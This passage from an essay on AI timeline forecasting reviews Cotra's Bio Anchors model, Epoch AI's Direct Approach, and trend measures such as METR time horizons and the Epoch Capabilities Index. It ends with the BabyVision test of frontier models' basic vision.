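| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 |
| Medium horizon | Feedback after about 9 hours | 3 × 10^34 |
| Long horizon | Feedback after about a year | 10^38 |
| Evolution | All the computation in animal brains since early neurons | 10^41 |

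She gave 15% weight to the short horizon, 30% to the medium and 20% to the long, according to CeSIA, a French AI safety centre. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* puts the total weight on all six comparisons at 90%, which leaves 25% for the other three. She gave the last 10% to the chance that all six were too low.

She then projected how fast hardware would get cheaper, how much more companies would spend, and how fast better algorithms would reduce the requirement. These projections gave a median date in the early 2050s. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved the median to 2040, with a 35% chance by 2036.

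Her rule for data also turned out to be wrong. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that training data should grow in direct proportion to the number of parameters, so α should be 1. If the two rules agree for a model of GPT-3's size, 175 billion parameters, then a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters needs about 4.4 times as much data under the new rule. At the growth rates she assumed, the extra data would delay the date by only a little over a year.

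### What ImageNet did to the date

By 2026, Ajeya Cotra's median date for transformative AI looked much too late to most forecasters in the field. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces most of the error to one number. She was close on spending and the price of computing, but she assumed that better algorithms would make each unit of compute 30% more useful each year. The figure from Epoch AI's later data is 200%. Algorithms and compute together grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold she had expected.

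Cotra's main source was Hernandez and Brown's estimate that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two and a half years, arguing that a single, well-defined test is easier to improve on than AI in general. Astral Codex Ten argues that AI in general improved faster than performance on this test, because AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target by 2019 and progress is faster on hard ones. Erdil and Besiroglu's much shorter halving times for harder ImageNet targets support this.

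The next table shows how long effective compute, the product of compute and algorithmic efficiency, would take to grow by a factor of 10^12. Growth by that factor would take GPT-3's training compute to roughly 10^35, close to the medium-horizon estimate. In the first three rows, actual compute grows about 2.8-fold a year, as her forecast implies.

| Source of the rate for algorithms | Gain from algorithms a year | Total growth a year | Years needed |
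|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, halving every 2.5 years | 1.3 times | 3.6 times | 22 |
| Hernandez and Brown, 16 months | 1.7 times | 4.7 times | 18 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 9 months | 2.5 times | 7.0 times | 14 |
| Epoch AI's later figures, for compute as well | 3.0 times | 10.7 times | 12 |

This calculation is simpler than her model, which also gave weight to much larger requirements and so produced later dates. But it shows how much the forecast depends on the assumed rate. Using the ImageNet rate without slowing it would have removed four of the 22 years, and using the rate from the best later ImageNet study would have removed eight.

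Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of her model. Astral Codex Ten credits the blogger Nostalgebraist with noticing early on that the complicated model might depend on only one or two guesses, and that the guess about algorithmic progress was one of them.

### The Direct Approach

In *The Direct Approach*, Epoch AI's forecast, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) start from the scaling curve for language models rather than a comparison with the brain. They ask how low a model's error must fall before people can't tell its writing from a person's.

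A language model's error, like CLIP's, is an average of −ln(p), where p is here the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Part of that is the floor, because nobody can predict human writing perfectly. The rest, the excess error, measures how much evidence each token of human text gives an ideal judge that the model didn't write it. To reach odds of ten to one, the judge needs

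tokens = ln(10) / excess error

or about 23 tokens if the excess is 0.1, and 230 if it is 0.01. Real judges are worse than ideal ones, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply the result by a slowdown factor. If a model can write something as long as a scientific paper without being caught, they reason, it can probably do the work that goes into one. The compute needed is therefore an upper limit, since a model could do useful science without writing like a person.

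The original curve, by Hoffmann and colleagues, implies that the excess is inversely proportional to compute to the power 0.154. Making the convincing passage ten times longer requires cutting the excess to a tenth, which takes 10^(1/0.154), or about 3 million, times as much compute. Projections of hardware, spending and algorithms then turn the compute requirement into a date, as in Cotra's model.

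In 2024, Besiroglu, Barnett and two colleagues re-examined the curve in *Chinchilla Scaling* and concluded that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted it badly. Their corrected exponents imply that a passage ten times longer requires about 400,000 times as much compute. Their increase in the floor, from 1.69 to 1.82, matters even more. For a model with an error of 1.83, it raises the number of tokens the ideal judge needs from about 16 to about 230. The floors fitted to vision models are uncertain in the same way.

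The method also assumes that a model can do a scientist's work if its text is indistinguishable from a scientist's. This is reasonable for a complete paper reporting real results, but the scaling curve measures average error over all kinds of web text. A small excess error could consist mostly of rare mistakes in the reasoning that science depends on.

### Why anyone forecasts from inputs

Inputs to AI have changed more steadily than most test scores. According to CeSIA, the compute used in leading models has multiplied by an average of 4.2 a year since 2010, training datasets by about 2.9, and hardware performance by 1.35. Epoch AI's researchers found that datasets for typical vision models grew much more slowly, by a factor of 1.23 a year, so no single growth rate describes all AI data.

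Forecasters can also measure some inputs before a model exists, whereas test scores only become available once someone has trained it. Companies plan data centres years ahead, and Cotra's forecast of spending was roughly correct even though she made it when the largest training runs cost a tiny fraction of what they do now.

For a fixed task, more data or computing power usually means less error. In 1998, Moravec listed what computer vision programs could do at different processing speeds, measured in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). At 1 MIPS, a program could follow a white line. At 10 it could track patches of grey, at 100 it could follow a road, and at 10,000 it could pick out objects in clutter. Character readers relied mostly on hand-built rules at 10 MIPS and learned from examples at 100. The pattern is persuasive, but he compiled the list in retrospect, and the programs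 improved along with the machines.

In Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky uses Cotra's method more modestly, to bound the date. He argues that if computing this century is likely to pass even some of the extreme requirements in Cotra's table, someone who expects no transformative AI this century has to explain why that much compute won't be enough. This is a fair use of the model, but it works only if hardware and spending keep growing for long enough, which no biological comparison can establish.

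### Where inputs mislead

Developers can replace one input with another. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months before GPT-5. A forecaster who ranked the two by training compute would have placed GPT-4.5 above GPT-5, the stronger model. OpenAI had shifted its effort towards reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) infers that GPT-5 probably wasn't built on a much better pre-trained model, and that OpenAI expected more from reinforcement learning than from further pre-training. Similarly, error in the ImageNet image recognition contest fell sevenfold between 2012 and 2017, although the training set didn't change.

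"Effective compute" is an attempt to account for better methods by converting them into an equivalent amount of hardware, but the conversion rate is extremely uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms improve about sixfold a year, with a range from 1 to 50. Over five years, the central estimate implies a gain of nearly 8,000 times, the low end no gain, and the high end about 300 million times. A forecaster who knew exactly how much compute companies would buy could therefore still be wrong by years, in either direction, about when a capability would arrive.

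The choice of unit can also change the answer. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, which Cotra equates to about 3,000 years of reading, and it was still much less useful than a person in nearly every job that involves language. Measured in words, a person learns from perhaps a hundredth as much data as GPT-3. But in the discussion below *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, one commenter estimated that a person takes in about a million bits a second through the senses, or 10^15 bits in 32 years. Another suggested that a token holds at most 20 bits, which would make GPT-3's training text 6 × 10^12 bits at most. By these estimates, a person learns from over 150 times as many bits as GPT-3. Neither count is wrong, but they support opposite conclusions about how much better learning methods could get.

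Reinforcement learning makes it even harder to choose a unit of data. A training example may now be an hours-long attempt to fix a program, generated by the model rather than collected. Cotra's horizon length is an attempt to account for how long an example takes, which a count of images or tokens leaves out.

Lower error on the training task may also do little to improve performance on the tasks people want done. When Google trained its vision models on a hundred times more image-text pairs, they got better at matching pictures with captions, but the question-answering system built on them barely improved.

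Trends in data and compute break when a limit on their growth is removed. Crowd workers and then weak labels removed a limit on the size of image datasets, and higher spending removed one on training compute after 2010. Each break looks obvious in hindsight, but until it happens, the old limit makes the trend look reliable.

### Extrapolating results instead

Forecasters can instead ignore inputs and extend the trend in what models can do. A lasting measure is hard to find, because models soon reach the top of the scale on most tests.

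The Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues, gets round this by combining many tests. It assumes that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's ability, C, and the test's difficulty, D:

score = σ(s × (C − D))

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in Erdil and Besiroglu's formula and s is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Models that have taken overlapping sets of tests make it possible to estimate all the values together. An easy test from 2023 and a hard one from 2026 then belong on one scale, even if no model has taken both.

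METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure that is easier to picture, called the 50% time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the length of task that a model completes half the time. This differs from Cotra's similarly named "horizon length", which describes training rather than performance.

The date predicted by extending such a trend depends heavily on the doubling time. Redwood Research assumed in August 2025 that horizons double every 170 days and calculated that in four years models would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability. That is 8.6 doublings, which implies a starting point of about 26 minutes if a month is 167 working hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024. At that rate, 8.6 doublings would take just over two years, which moves the date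 from 2029 to the autumn of 2027.

Forecasts based on results have also had to change quickly. In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, made predictions for 2026. In March she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that those about software already felt "much too conservative". AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that one of its forecasters had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers. The project's dates then moved only slightly earlier by August, according to its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

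The index has also had a break in its trend. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024, at about 15 points a year. Extending the earlier trend from that month would have predicted only about half of the gain over the next two years.

Both measures have limitations. A point on Epoch AI's index doesn't correspond to any particular ability, and the index depends on which tests it includes. A model could improve greatly at judging distances in photographs without moving up the index much, if few of the tests require that. METR's figures apply to tasks that are fairly self-contained and easy to score, unlike much of a programmer's job. METR also said in May 2026 that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, a limit the best models had already reached.

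The two approaches can be combined. The AI Futures Project's original model used METR's horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need, then projected when that compute would be available. This replaces Cotra's biological comparisons, the least certain part of her forecast, with measurements of real models. The uncertainty about algorithms remains, and the method adds the assumption that long software tasks are the right thing to measure.

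### Basic vision in frontier models

A model with a long time horizon or a high score on the index may still have poor vision. *BabyVision*, published in January 2026, tests visual skills that children have before they can read, using 388 questions of 22 types. The tasks include telling nearly identical shapes apart, following one line through a tangle and working out how an object looks from another side. The questions require almost no knowledge, so a model can't make up for poor vision with facts learned from text.

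Adults averaged 94.1%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best model tested, scored 49.7%, below the level of six-year-olds. That model dates from late 2025, and newer ones have very likely done better, since other predictions made that winter were out of date within weeks. But Gemini 3 was among the strongest models at the time and could answer difficult questions in science and mathematics.

Someone forecasting from the number of training images would have predicted the opposite result. A six-year-old has seen about 950 million images, assuming Moravec's ten images a second and 12 waking hours a day, and nearly all of them were almost identical to the one before. Google had trained vision models on 100 billion different images by early 2025. Even if Gemini 3 was trained on only a tenth of that number, it would have seen about ten times as many images as the child, and far more varied ones.

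However, the child's images differ in kind from web photographs. They come in sequence, from two eyes that the child can point at things, and the child can check by touch what it sees. Web photographs come with captions, which seldom describe where one line crosses another. The training method probably matters too, as it did for LingBot-Vision's depth estimation. More compute alone may not close the gap, since models in *Not All Error Yields to Scale* answered many of the same questions wrongly at every scale tested.

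An outside forecaster couldn't have made the calculation properly in any case, because Google doesn't publish how many images Gemini 3 trained on.
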